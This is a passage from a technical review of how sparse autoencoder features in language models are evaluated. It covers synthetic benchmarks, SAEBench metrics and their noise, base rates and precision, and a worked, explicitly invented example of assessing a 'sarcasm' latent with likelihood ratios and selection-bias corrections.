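Dictionary size is one likely reason. With only 4,096 latents, no SAE could average 0.83 over 16,384 nearly perpendicular features, so Korznikov and colleagues probably used a much wider dictionary. Their score then measures recall, and every feature an SAE misses lowers it. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used a narrow dictionary and averaged over latents, so an SAE could score well by learning a quarter of the features cleanly.

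Training is another factor. Matryoshka SAEs tend to have many dead latents on this dataset when few can be active at once. SAE training often includes an extra term that revives dead latents by making them reconstruct what the others missed. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso designed a version of this term for Matryoshka SAEs and found that it improved them, especially when few latents were active, such as 15. They also tested between 15 and 45 active latents, a range that includes the true average of 34. A setting of 100 is far above that average.

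Neither study varies dictionary size and scoring separately, so we can't tell how much of the difference between their results each explains. BatchTopK also did much worse in the study by Korznikov and colleagues, which suggests that some of the cause is not specific to Matryoshka SAEs. Researchers who claim that one type of SAE finds more real features therefore need to specify the dictionary size, the sparsity and whether they mean recall or precision.

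### Known features in trained networks

Artificial activations do not come from a trained network, so for more realistic tests, researchers have looked for trained networks in which they know some of the features.

Board games were an early choice because the rules determine what there is to know about a position. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) trained SAEs on networks that play chess and Othello. For chess, the list of known properties includes 768 yes-or-no properties, one for each of the 12 kinds of piece on each of the 64 squares. The coverage score is the best F1 that any latent achieves for a property, averaged over the list.

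Coverage is a form of recall. *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (2025) explains that a perfect score requires only one perfect latent per property, so the rest of the dictionary could be meaningless. A latent that matches no listed property may still be real, because it could track a strategy nobody listed. On these tests, *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that Matryoshka SAEs performed about as well as other types with up to 150 active latents, and somewhat worse above that.

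*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) applied the idea to language. It used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 small should complete with "Mary". Earlier work had identified three properties that matter for this task: the name that appears once, the repeated name, and which of them comes first.

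They calculated a direction for each value of each property. The direction for "Mary is the right answer" was the average activation over sentences where that was true, minus the average over all sentences. Editing activations with these directions gave precise control over the model's answers, and some SAEs trained on the same kind of sentence gave nearly as much.

Makelov and colleagues warn that concepts chosen by people, as in the board-game tests, may not be the ones the network uses. Their method reduces this risk by testing the chosen directions through intervention, but it needs a well-understood task, and the choice of properties strongly affected the results. The method is a good way to measure whether an SAE finds known features, but it does not provide the complete list of features needed for a base rate.

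InterpBench trains networks to contain a known circuit. A researcher writes a small program, and a compiler called Tracr converts it into the weights of a transformer, the type of network used in language models. Compiled weights look unnatural, so the researcher then trains a new transformer to carry out the same steps in the same components. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) explains that this keeps the known circuit but makes the weights more like those of an ordinary network.

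Several projects from 2026 extend this work:

- *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) adds descriptions to 163 components in 84 InterpBench circuits, based on the original programs. Researchers can therefore check whether an automatically written explanation of a component is correct.
- *Sparse Transformer* (2026) uses a network in which each active neuron in certain layers adds one known vector to the output. SAEs recovered these vectors less well than transcoders, which learn to predict a layer's output from its input. The average similarity to the true vectors was 53% higher for transcoders.
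- *SharedSAE* (2026) trains one dictionary for several language models and checks the method on artificial data with 512 planted concepts. Making the models share latents recovered the concepts as well as matching separate SAEs afterwards.

These tests are closer to real networks than random vectors are, but the tasks are small or the architecture is unusual. The planted-concept check for *SharedSAE* shows that sharing can preserve true features, but not that the latents found in the actual language models are true features.

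### Whether the results apply to language models

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe SynthSAEBench as a lower-bound test. SAEs rely on the assumption that features are linear directions. If they fail on synthetic data built to satisfy that assumption, they are unlikely to work on a language model, where it may be only partly true. Critics who blame poor SAE results on non-linear features would therefore still have to explain why SAEs fail on data that has no such features.

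The benchmark also reproduces several patterns seen in language models. Matryoshka SAEs do well on measures of latent quality but reconstruct poorly, Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstruct well but do poorly on those measures, and linear probes outperform both. These patterns support using the benchmark to compare SAE designs. They are weaker evidence that scores would be similar in language models, since two datasets can rank the same SAEs identically but have very different base rates.

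The lower-bound argument also assumes that the artificial data is easier than real data in every important way, which is doubtful. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that their features overlap about as much as a billion features would in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B. If such a model represents far fewer features, its features may overlap less and be easier to separate. Korznikov and colleagues use a 100-dimensional test in which the features overlap even more. They argue that a realistic setting would only be harder because real features are also correlated, but they don't account for the greater number of dimensions in a real model.

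TopK recovered 99.9% of the features in the simple test, but on Gemma-2-2B it did not clearly outperform SAEs with frozen random parts. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that its success was an artefact of the simplified data. The other SAEs' failures could also be artefacts, so the 7% to 9% figure should not be treated as an estimate for language models.

The most basic limit of these benchmarks is that researchers choose the number of features, their firing rates and their correlations, which are all unknown for a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge this and add that real networks may contain phenomena that nobody has thought to model. Design choices can also affect the scores. Making feature strengths more variable raised the MCC of every SAE they tested but lowered its F1.

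General claims are easier to test this way than rates. One counterexample is enough to refute the claim that good reconstruction guarantees true features, and both benchmarks provide several. Artificial data can also suggest predictions to test elsewhere. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* predicts that larger dictionaries recover more features, in order from the most common to the least. If so, some latents in a small SAE should reappear in every larger one, which researchers can check in a language model without knowing its true features.

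## Benchmarks that score features in real language models

Ordinary language models have no known features to compare latents with, so benchmarks for them test properties that a good SAE should have. The standard collection is *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), which applied eight metrics to more than 200 SAEs of seven types. Three metrics concern reconstruction, the removal of dangerous biology knowledge, and latents that fail to fire because a more specific latent fires instead. The other five bear more directly on whether latents are real.

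### Five metrics and what they test

Sparse probing tests how accurately the best latent for a concept identifies texts containing it. Karvonen and colleagues use 35 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising French text or a person's profession, and pick the latent whose average activation differs most between texts with and without the concept. On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, classifiers that used raw activations instead of latents had an accuracy of 0.65, and every SAE did significantly better. The chosen latent may still respond to something broader than the concept. For example, a latent that fires on all Romance languages would perfectly separate French from English and German.

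For auto-interpretability, Karvonen and colleagues use a form of detection. GPT-4o-mini writes a description of a latent from some passages that activate it, then predicts which of 14 other passages also activate it. Two are among those that activate the latent most strongly, two are a weighted sample of its activating passages, and ten are random.

RAVEL is the causal editing test described earlier. Researchers train a mask on 7,000 examples to select which latents to transfer, so the score applies to the selected set as a whole.

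Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) uses several classes of the same kind, such as accountants, architects and dentists. Researchers train a probe to recognise each class, then zero the N latents most relevant to one class. They measure how much accuracy each probe loses and subtract the average loss for the other probes from the loss for that class's probe. If the accountant probe's accuracy falls by 15 percentage points and the others' falls by 2 on average, the score is 0.13.

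For Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR), researchers train a probe to tell professors from nurses using only male professors and female nurses, so the probe also learns to rely on gender. They then remove the N latents most relevant to gender and test the probe on texts in which profession and gender are independent. If its accuracy rises from 65% to 75%, and a probe trained on profession without the bias gets 95%, the score is 10/30, or 0.33.

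TPP and SCR involve ablating latents, but they measure the effect on a probe that the researchers trained, not on the language model's output. A good score therefore doesn't show that the model uses those latents. Of the five metrics, only RAVEL measures a change in what the model predicts.

| Metric | Latents scored | What a high score suggests about one of them |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | The best 1, 2 or 5 for each concept | Its activation carries information about the concept |
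| Auto-interpretability | 1,000 chosen at random, excluding dead ones | Its description predicts which passages activate it |
| RAVEL | A set selected by a trained mask | It belongs to a set that can change one fact and leave others alone |
| TPP | The N most relevant to each class | It belongs to a set that matters to one probe more than to others |
| SCR | The N most relevant to an unwanted concept | It belongs to a set that carries much of that concept |

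### Averages and best latents

None of these scores is the share of latents that are real. For four of the five metrics, researchers select latents because they are relevant to a labelled concept, so those scores indicate whether the dictionary contains something useful for that concept, which is closer to recall than to a base rate. Sparse probing with one latent for each of 35 concepts covers at most 35 of the roughly 65,000 latents in the largest dictionaries that Karvonen and colleagues trained, or about 0.05%. They acknowledge that metrics based on labelled concepts examine only a fraction of an SAE's latents.

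Auto-interpretability comes closest to a base rate because the latents are a random sample. But the published score is an average accuracy, and the mix of passages inflates it. Ten of the 14 passages are random. If none of those ten activates the latent, a judge that always answers "no" scores 10/14, or 0.71. A judge that recognises only the two strongest of the four activating passages scores 12/14, or 0.86.

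In his audit of SAEBench, Chanin measured an average score of 0.84 for a public SAE with about 65,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B. A judge that always answered "no" would score about 0.71, so 0.84 is less than halfway from that baseline to a perfect score. Chanin also replaced the weights of a smaller SAE with random ones, adjusted so that about as many latents fired as before. Its score fell from 0.79 to 0.69, close to the baseline.

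An individual latent's score is also coarse, because each mistake among the 14 passages changes it by 0.07. Only four of those passages activate the latent, so a description that misses half of the latent's activating contexts can easily score as well as one that misses a tenth.

### Differences that could be noise

Chanin ran each metric five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed. If *s* is the standard deviation of the five scores, he recommends ignoring a difference between two SAEs, each scored once, unless it is greater than

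2.78 × √2 × *s* ≈ 3.93*s*

The √2 accounts for the noise in both scores. The 2.78 comes from the t-distribution and allows for the uncertainty in estimating *s* from five runs. Two equally good SAEs would differ by more than this only 5% of the time.

| Metric | Average score | Minimum reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Auto-interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, best latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
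| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

Two SAEs that score 0.84 and 0.85 for auto-interpretability are therefore indistinguishable after one run each. For TPP, the minimum reliable difference is almost as large as the score. A newer version of sparse probing, with 113 datasets instead of 5, reduces the minimum reliable difference for the best latent from 0.035 to 0.004.

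The minimum of 0.016 applies to averages over 1,000 latents. When Chanin scored 200 latents on a smaller SAE, the auto-interpretability score varied by about 0.010 between runs instead of 0.003. By the same formula, the minimum would then be about 0.04. The gap of 0.03 between trained and partly random SAEs in Korznikov and colleagues' abstract also came from samples of 200 latents, so it could be due to noise, although their scoring method was different.

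### Checking the metrics against known features

A repeatable score can still measure the wrong thing, so Chanin tested whether SAEs with better scores had also learned the features better. He trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench, the artificial dataset with 16,384 known features, and built versions of sparse probing, TPP and SCR for it. Auto-interpretability and RAVEL need real language, so he couldn't include them, which leaves the metric that comes closest to a base rate without this check.

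Sparse probing did best, with a rank correlation of 0.70 with the SAEs' true quality (the average similarity between latents and features) when it used the single best latent and tasks about one feature. With 16 latents, almost every SAE had an accuracy above 0.99, although their true quality ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. A classifier that can combine 16 latents and fit its own thresholds can detect a feature that no single latent represents cleanly, so an SAE can reach an accuracy of 0.99 even if its latents are mixtures of features.

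Chanin also built a perfect SAE whose latents were the 4,096 most frequent true features. When he removed ten latents, the usual number, this SAE scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained ones. One possible reason is that the perfect SAE represents the unwanted feature with only a latent or two, so removing ten also removes others that the probe needs. When he removed 500, the correlation between SCR and true quality was −0.64, so better SAEs tended to score worse. TPP had almost no correlation with true quality when he removed ten latents.

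SCR's correlation with true quality also depended on the artificial data. At ten latents, it ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 across versions of the dataset with different firing rates and feature strengths. Each new version had only five trained SAEs, so the individual correlations are imprecise, but a metric whose accuracy varies this much on similar data is hard to trust on a language model.

The audit's negative controls use features that the SAE probably does not track. An SAE with 4,096 latents cannot have a separate latent for each of 16,384 features, and Chanin assumes it learns roughly the 4,096 most frequent. Better SAEs should therefore not score higher on tasks about the other 12,288. Sparse probing mostly passed this check, with correlations with true quality between 0.01 and 0.23 for single untracked features. TPP failed, with a correlation of 0.42 for untracked features and −0.03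 for tracked ones.

Even sparse probing had correlations of about 0.7 on untracked features in versions of the dataset where those features fired more often or feature strengths varied more. This is probably because latents for correlated features can stand in for the missing one. For example, a latent for French text would help to detect mentions of Paris even if the dictionary had no Paris latent. These controls expose a faulty metric, but to get a false-positive rate from them, researchers would have to count how many untracked features had a latent that passed a stated threshold.

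In the audit's language-model checks, Chanin trained four SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and scored them repeatedly during training. When he removed 50 or more latents, TPP fell for all four SAEs as training continued. SCR with ten latents fell for two. Someone who relied on these scores would conclude that further training made the SAEs worse.

TPP rose during training when Chanin removed ten or fewer latents. This is evidence against the explanation that training makes a concept harder to remove by splitting it among more latents, which would be expected to lower TPP most when only a few are removed. Chanin recommends avoiding both metrics. Karvonen and colleagues had already noticed that TPP was higher for SAEs on an untrained Pythia model than on the trained one. They warn that this comparison may mislead, because probes on the untrained model are less accurate to begin with.

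Chanin shuffled an SAE's decoder so that each latent had another latent's direction. TPP and SCR fell to about zero, and RAVEL fell from 0.70 to 0.29. Sparse probing and auto-interpretability, which depend only on when a latent fires, changed by no more than the noise.

### How often the concept occurs in text

The tests also depend on a second base rate besides π, which is how often the latent fires or the concept occurs in text. As an earlier example showed, a description can do well on a balanced test and badly in ordinary text. How badly it does depends on its error rates and the share of positive examples.

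Suppose a description fits 90% of the tokens on which a latent fires (its sensitivity) and excludes 90% of the others (its specificity). On a balanced test with 1,000 tokens of each kind, it fits 900 activating tokens and 100 others, so its precision is 90%. If the latent fires on one token in 1,000 in ordinary text, then in a million tokens the description fits 900 of the 1,000 activating tokens and 99,900 of the rest, so its precision is 900/100,800, or about 0.9%.

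The description is equally good in both cases. The following table shows how much its precision changes with the share of positive examples, using shares from some real tests.

| Setting | Share of positive examples | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI's detection test | 71% | 96% |
| Balanced test | 50% | 90% |
| SAEBench auto-interpretability | 29% | 78% |
| Lowest share allowed in SAEBench probing | 20% | 69% |
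| One activating token in 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.9% |

EleutherAI used 50 activating and 20 non-activating passages per latent, and corrected for the imbalance by averaging the accuracies on the two kinds. This makes scores comparable between tests, but they do not estimate precision in ordinary text.

Precision also depends on the unit of text. If a latent's firings were spread evenly at random, one that fired on one token in 1,000 would fire somewhere in about 12% of the 128-token passages used in SAEBench. A description with the same 90% sensitivity and specificity for whole passages would then have a precision of 55%. Real firings tend to cluster in a few texts, so both the share of passages and the precision would be lower. A precision figure is hard to interpret without both the unit and the firing rate.

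More examples per latent would help, but rare latents need a great many. For 90% precision on a latent that fires once in 1,000 tokens, the description can wrongly fit at most about one in 10,000 of the other tokens. If the judge makes no mistakes on 50 non-activating examples, the true error rate could still be almost 6%, which would mean a precision below 2%. Researchers would need about 30,000 non-activating examples without a mistake to be 95% confident that the error rate was under one in 10,000.

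Starting from the description tests precision with less compute because it doesn't require thousands of irrelevant passages. EleutherAI had a language model write ten passages that fitted each description and counted how many activated the latent. For a significant fraction of the descriptions, the passages did not activate the latent, perhaps because the descriptions missed essential context or the model wrote poor examples. Invented passages also may not resemble ordinary text.

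Researchers can also choose harder counterexamples. EleutherAI suggests passages that activate latents with similar directions. If a latent responds to "stop" only after "don't", a passage about a bus stop is a much better test than one about gardening. But two similar latents can activate on the same passage, a problem EleutherAI had not fully solved.

Whether a precision of 0.9% is a serious problem depends on the claim. A token that fits the description is still nine times more likely than a random token to activate the latent, so the description is informative. But anyone who took it as a definition of what activates the latent would be wrong about 99% of the tokens that fit. The same problem arises in reverse when probing uses a latent to predict a property of the text. If one text in 1,000 were deceptive, a latent that detected deception with 90% sensitivity and specificity would be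 wrong about 99% of the texts it flagged.

### Whether interpretable latents steer better

*Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether SAEs with higher auto-interpretability scores are also better for steering, as they should be if a clear description were good evidence that the network uses a latent. The test used 90 SAEs on three language models, covering five SAE types and six sparsity levels.

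They measured interpretability with SAEBench. For steering, they used 100 latents from each SAE and had a language model rate the responses from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria: expressing the concept, following the instruction and writing fluently. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a response that gets zero on any of them, for example by ignoring the instruction, scores zero overall.

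The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between the SAEs' interpretability and steering scores was 0.30, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.42. Without ties, this means that the more interpretable SAE was also better for steering in about 65% of all pairs, compared with 50% if the scores were unrelated. The correlation was strongest for the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54, and absent or slightly negative for those with 520 or more active latents per token.

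These correlations are between averages for whole SAEs, so they do not show whether a latent with a clearer description is likely to steer better. One SAE could beat another on both averages even if, within each SAE, the latents with the clearest descriptions steered no better than the rest. Clearer descriptions could also go with better steering within each SAE even if the averages were uncorrelated across SAEs. Someone judging a single latent would need the correlation across latents in the same SAE.

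Wang and colleagues then selected the latents that most changed the model's confidence in its next token. Average steering scores roughly doubled, from 0.13–0.17 to 0.29–0.40 depending on the model, but remained low on a scale that goes up to 2. Their correlation with interpretability fell to 0.08, not significantly different from zero. They conclude that interpretability and steering diverge most among the latents that steer best.

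That conclusion goes beyond what the comparison shows. The steering scores came from the selected latents, but the interpretability scores were still averages for the whole SAE. The selected latents could have been much more or less interpretable than the others, and this analysis would not have detected it. The result does show that an SAE's average interpretability is a poor guide to how well its best latents steer.

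### What a base-rate benchmark would report

A benchmark could supply the three numbers needed to estimate π (the pass rate, *a* and *s*) if researchers made some changes to what they sample and publish.

To provide a base rate, a benchmark would have to publish a score for each latent in a random sample from a stated pool, or at least the share above a threshold fixed in advance. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* comes close. People took the same kind of intruder test as the judge in the Boltz-1 study, with a 20% chance of guessing correctly. Their average accuracy across 105 latents was 64%. A third of the latents scored above 80%, and one in seven below 30%. Guessing would almost never produce a score above 80% on ten trials.

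Guessing would score 20%, but single-word latents from a random network would probably score much higher. A base-rate benchmark would therefore run the same test on null latents matched to the real ones for firing frequency and variety of activating tokens. To test a claim about a latent's direction, the benchmark would also need random or shuffled directions as controls.

The benchmark would also include known negatives, claims that researchers know to be false. Researchers could make these simply by swapping descriptions between latents. EleutherAI scored random descriptions for comparison, and similar swaps could show how often a wrong description passes. Swapping descriptions between latents with similar directions would be a harder test, and closer to the errors that get into papers. Researchers are more likely to mislabel a latent that responds to all bridges as "the Golden Gate Bridge"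 than as "French text". A benchmark should report error rates for both nulls and swapped descriptions, because they measure different errors.

Researchers could measure sensitivity by planting features in a model during training or by using one of the few tasks they understand well. Without such known positives, they could still calculate a minimum for π.

The published intruder scores are consistent with very different base rates, depending on the missing numbers. Suppose a latent passes if it scores above 80%, so that a third of latents pass, and that 70% of real features would pass. If 10% of matched nulls also passed, the base rate would be 39%, and 82% of the passing latents would be real. If 30% of the nulls passed, the base rate would be 8%, and only 18% of the passing latents would be real.

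For claims about descriptions, the benchmark should also publish sensitivity and specificity separately, with the number of examples behind each and the latent's firing rate in ordinary text. Readers could then calculate precision for the text they care about. A single accuracy figure combines errors on activating and non-activating passages in whatever proportion the researchers sampled them.

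## Assessing one finding from start to finish

Suppose a researcher searches an SAE for a latent that represents sarcasm and finds a promising candidate. The case and its numbers are invented, but a real assessment would need the same steps.

### The claim, the pool and the base rate

The dictionary has 10,000 latents. The researcher collects 400 online comments, half sarcastic and half sincere, measures how well each latent separates the two kinds, and keeps the best 100. One of these fires on comments such as "Oh great, another Monday meeting", and a language model labels the latent "sarcasm".

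She turns the label into a falsifiable claim: in English online comments, the latent fires on some form of sarcasm but not on sincere remarks, and the network uses it to set the tone of its reply. Lee and colleagues argue that such a claim also needs clear criteria for success and failure, so she sets a pass mark for each test before running it.

The pool is the 100 shortlisted latents, so if the network represents sarcasm with a single latent, the base rate is 1%. If separate latents represent mock praise, mock agreement and other forms, it could be 10%. She uses both values because she has no way to choose between them. Even 1% may be too high, since an SAE can miss a feature. The scores on the first 400 comments determined the shortlist, so she cannot count them again as evidence.

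### Adding the evidence

She runs three tests on new comments. The pass rates below would come from planted features and nulls in a real assessment.

- A language model predicts from the label which comments activate the latent. Real latents pass 80% of the time and spurious ones 40%, a likelihood ratio of 2.
- She retrains the SAE from new starting weights and looks for the latent again. Real latents reappear 60% of the time and spurious ones 10%, a ratio of 6.
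- She raises the latent's activation and checks whether the replies become more sarcastic without changing in other ways. Real latents pass 60% of the time and spurious ones 6%, a ratio of 10.

The latent passes all three. If the tests are independent, the combined ratio is 2 × 6 × 10 = 120. A base rate of 10% means prior odds of 1 to 9, so the final odds are 120 to 9, a probability of 93%. A base rate of 1% gives 120 to 99, or 55%.

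| Evidence so far | Combined ratio | Base rate 10% | Base rate 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 10% | 1% |
| Description score | 2 | 18% | 2% |
| Recurrence as well | 12 | 57% | 11% |
| Intervention as well, with a ratio of 10 | 120 | 93% | 55% |
| Intervention as well, with a ratio of 3 | 36 | 80% | 27% |

The intervention adds the most to this assessment, so its controls deserve the most attention. Hu and colleagues recommend stating what a component is supposed to do and predicting which later quantities should change and which should not. Here, the replies should become more sarcastic but no more hostile. Lee and colleagues warn that many proposed features fail this kind of check, because changing them affects several behaviours at once or works on some inputs but not on similar ones.

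The edit itself can also cause damage. If the researcher replaces the activation *x* with the SAE's edited reconstruction, she also removes everything the SAE failed to reconstruct. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend adding only the change in the latent to the original activation:

x′ = x + (f′ − f)d

Here *f* and *f′* are the latent's old and new activations, and *d* is its direction. Any effect on the replies then comes from the change in the latent, not from reconstruction error.

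She also needs a demanding comparison. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) studied multiple-choice questions with a sentence saying an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. This cue made three models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. Eftekharizadeh tested whether the models used the cue again when they explained their answers. In the strongest case, editing along a direction that encoded the cue had a clearly larger effect than editing along a random direction with matched geometry. But a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled cue labels reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect. Most of the apparent effect therefore did not depend on which option the cue named, and a comparison with a random direction alone would not have shown this.

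The equivalent control for the sarcasm latent is to shuffle the labels on the first 400 comments, repeat the whole search, and steer with the latents that rank highest. If many of those also make the replies more sarcastic, the ratio is well below 10.

### Why the ratios cannot simply be multiplied

Multiplying the three ratios assumes that spurious latents which pass one test are no more likely than other spurious latents to pass the next. This assumption fails if the same artefact helps a latent pass more than one test.

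Suppose some latents respond only to stock phrases such as "yeah, right". These phrases are common in sarcastic comments, so the label "sarcasm" predicts the latents' activations fairly well. Like the cues for reasoning mentioned earlier, such a phrase can also produce a matching latent in every training run. Steering with one of these latents makes the model write "yeah, right", which a judge rates as sarcastic. The label "sarcasm" therefore passes all three tests, even though the latents respond only to stock phrases.

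Among 1,000 spurious latents that have already passed the description test, we would expect 100 to reappear after retraining and 60 to pass the intervention test. If the retraining and intervention tests were independent, 6 of the 100 that reappear would also pass the intervention test. But if phrase latents tend to pass both, the number could be 20, which would raise the intervention test's false-positive rate among latents that reappear from 6% to 20%. If real latents still pass 60% of the time, its likelihood ratio would fall from 10 to 3.

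The combined ratio is now 2 × 6 × 3 = 36. The probability that the sarcasm latent is real falls from 93% to 80% at a base rate of 10%, and from 55% to 27% at a base rate of 1%. The general rule is to calculate each test's ratio among candidates that have passed the earlier tests.

After retraining, a test with different weaknesses adds more evidence. The researcher could use sarcastic comments that contain no stock phrase and sincere ones that do, such as "Yeah, right next to the station". A latent that responds to stock phrases rather than sarcasm would fail this test, so passing it would add evidence that retraining did not provide.

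She could also avoid multiplying by running all three tests on the same null latents and counting how many pass all three. Under independence, only 0.24% of spurious latents would pass, compared with 29% of real ones. If none of 1,000 nulls passed, the true rate could still be about 0.3%, giving a ratio of about 96. The nulls have to include the relevant artefacts, in this case phrase latents.

Examples within one test can overlap in the same way. Kamitani and Shirakawa give a formula for the effective number of observations when *n* measurements of the same signal have errors with a correlation of ρ:

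n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the correlation between replies is 0.1, 100 steered replies give about as much information as 9 independent ones, and 1,000 give about as much as 10. The correlation could arise if one language model judges every reply and tends to misclassify exaggeration as sarcasm. After the first few dozen replies, using a different judge would help more than adding replies.

### Working back to the base rate

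As with a single test, the researcher can work back from the confidence she wants to the base rate it requires. For 95%, she divides odds of 19 to 1 by the combined likelihood ratio to get the prior odds:

19 / 120 = 0.16, which is a base rate of about 14%

19 / 36 = 0.53, which is a base rate of about 35%

The reverse calculation helps because nobody knows the base rate, and a single figure such as "93% likely to be real" is given without showing the base rate used to calculate it. The reverse calculation replaces that assumption with a condition readers can judge. Someone who thinks half of the shortlisted latents are real can accept the finding, while someone who thinks 5% are real can reject it. They can still agree on the strength of the evidence and see that they disagree about what share of the shortlist is real.

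The calculation is also useful when only a lower bound on the base rate is known. If a null experiment showed that at least 40% of the latents in a comparable pool were real, the probability that the finding is real would reach 95% even with the lower ratio of 36. A lower bound of 20% would be enough only if the tests were independent.

It also shows how much more evidence to collect. At a base rate of 10%, reaching 95% takes a combined ratio of 171. The existing tests give 36, so one more test with a conditional ratio of about 5 would be enough. At a base rate of 1%, the extra test would need a ratio of about 52, which is probably unrealistic for a test that shares any weakness with the others.

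### How choosing the best latent inflates its score

The researcher could have made a much simpler mistake by reporting the top latent's accuracy on the first 400 comments. A latent with no connection to sarcasm would be right about half the time, with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points. Kamitani and Shirakawa calculate that the best of 10,000 independent chance results is typically about 3.7 standard deviations above average. The best of 10,000 useless latents would therefore be about 59% accurate on those comments, but its expected accuracy on 400 new ones would be 50%.

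The same inflation affects latents that do carry some information, because the winner is likely to be both good and lucky. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) derives the correction for systems that repeatedly propose changes to themselves and keep the one that scores best. In its model, the winner's expected true lead over the average candidate is

true lead = h² × measured lead

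where h² is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between candidates. Suppose half the variation in the latents' accuracies is real and half is noise. If the average accuracy is 50% and the top latent scores 64%, its expected true accuracy is 57%. With less noise, more of the lead would survive.

This kind of bias can occur without ranking. The same paper includes an example with a single candidate whose true effect is harmful and equal in size to one standard deviation of the noise. If researchers accept the candidate only when its measured effect is positive, the accepted measurements exceed the true effect by about 1.5 standard deviations on average. A researcher who publishes a steering result only when it has the expected sign would create a similar bias.

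*Valuing Winners* (2026), which studies randomized experiments, finds that selection bias is largest when samples are small, noise is high and the leading options are nearly tied. So a sarcasm latent that barely beats the next ten needs a new measurement more than one with a clear lead. When the winner is clear, correcting for selection can make the estimate less accurate overall, because the correction adds noise.

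### Fresh data and a hypothesis fixed in advance

Testing on new comments removes the inflation because the luck that helped the latent get selected does not carry over to them. But the researcher has to choose the latent, its label, the pass marks and the steering strength before she runs the test. If she tries several labels on the new comments and keeps the best, those comments become part of the search and no longer correct the inflation.

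Eftekharizadeh divided the questions into three sets to prevent this. The first was for developing the methods, the second for settling the remaining choices, such as where in the network to intervene, and the third for a single final analysis. Eftekharizadeh also chose the site before seeing the effect of any intervention there, since picking the layer where an intervention works and then reporting that it works would be circular.

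Researchers can make such commitments checkable by recording them publicly, which is called preregistration. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), a study of sign errors in language models' mathematics, tested six predictions. The researchers locked each prediction and its numerical pass mark in a version-control system before computing any results on the held-out data. They tested each prediction once, and the paper reports the failures too.

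A preregistered measure can still be invalid. *HiPACE* (2026) studied feature absorption, in which a specific latent takes over some of a more general latent's firings. Its preregistered measure gave a correlation of 0.41 in the opposite direction to the prediction, which the researchers traced to size differences between the groups of concepts they were comparing. They reported the failure, developed a new measure on one part of the data, and froze it before testing it on another.

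*Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026) also preregistered a prediction about a geometric property of SAE latents and found the reverse. It argues that the result is trustworthy because every analytic choice was fixed before anyone inspected the data. Fixing them in advance is good evidence that nobody steered the analysis towards the surprising answer, but the measure can still have a confound, as *HiPACE* shows.

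Fresh data has the same limit. If the new comments also contain "yeah, right", a phrase latent will pass again. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) proves a related result about choosing treatments. In its example, researchers fit a straight line to a curved relationship. The line is accurate on most of the data, but following it means choosing the highest level of treatment, where the true benefit is zero. Testing on separate data from the same source does not remove the error, because few of those cases are near that level. Similarly, a researcher who tests gentle steering and extrapolates to strong steering could make a false prediction however many comments she uses.

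### How much confidence a use requires

Whether 80% or 27% is enough depends on the costs of being wrong. If acting on a real latent brings a gain G and acting on a spurious one causes a loss L, acting is worthwhile when the probability that the latent is real exceeds

L / (L + G)

In exploratory work, following up a false lead might waste a day, while following up a real one might save nine. A lead is then worth following up if the probability that it is real is above 10%. For the sarcasm latent, that probability is 27% even in the least favourable case. At a base rate of 1%, it was already 11% after the first two tests, so the researcher could reasonably have followed up the latent then.

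Suppose a company wants its moderation system to ignore threats whenever the sarcasm latent fires. If the latent is spurious, the system will dismiss sincere threats. If that harm is 99 times as large as the benefit of fewer false alarms, the threshold is 99%. Reaching it would require a base rate of 45% with the ratio of 120, or 73% with the ratio of 36. The company would also have to measure how often the latent fires on sincere threats, because even a real sarcasm latent will sometimes do so.

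Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, similarly argue that SAEs are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to acting on known ones. In the main negative results they review, researchers specified the concept first. Across 113 text-classification tasks, for example, classifiers built on SAE latents did not beat those built on the original activations. In another study, prompting and fine-tuning both steered models better than SAEs did.

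The positive results that Peng and colleagues describe come from searches whose goal is to find a concept. One project used an SAE to find concepts that predict how much attention a news headline gets. Researchers can then label the headlines directly for a suggested concept and test whether those labels predict attention, without using the latent. Peng and colleagues conclude that later checks can catch an unreliable latent when it is used for discovery, but that its errors directly harm the result when it is used for detection or steering.

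This is a good reason to accept leads that are less likely to be true, but the check tests only the claim about the text. Labelling comments for sarcasm can show that sarcasm predicts angry replies, but not that the network uses a sarcasm latent. Checking the suggested concepts can't reveal the ones the dictionary missed, either. Peng and colleagues also acknowledge that SAE results on known concepts are improving and that some researchers consider those uses more important.

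### What to report

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a reporting procedure for claims that go beyond exploration. Applied to the sarcasm latent, it would have the researcher report:

- the behaviour and inputs she is explaining, the kinds of explanation she allowed, and how she measured error
- how much of the behaviour the explanation leaves out, for example the sarcastic replies that remain when she removes the latent
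- any other latents or groups of latents that explain the behaviour equally well
- how much the results vary with the random seed, the comments and the choices in the analysis
- the results of the same analysis on suitable nulls
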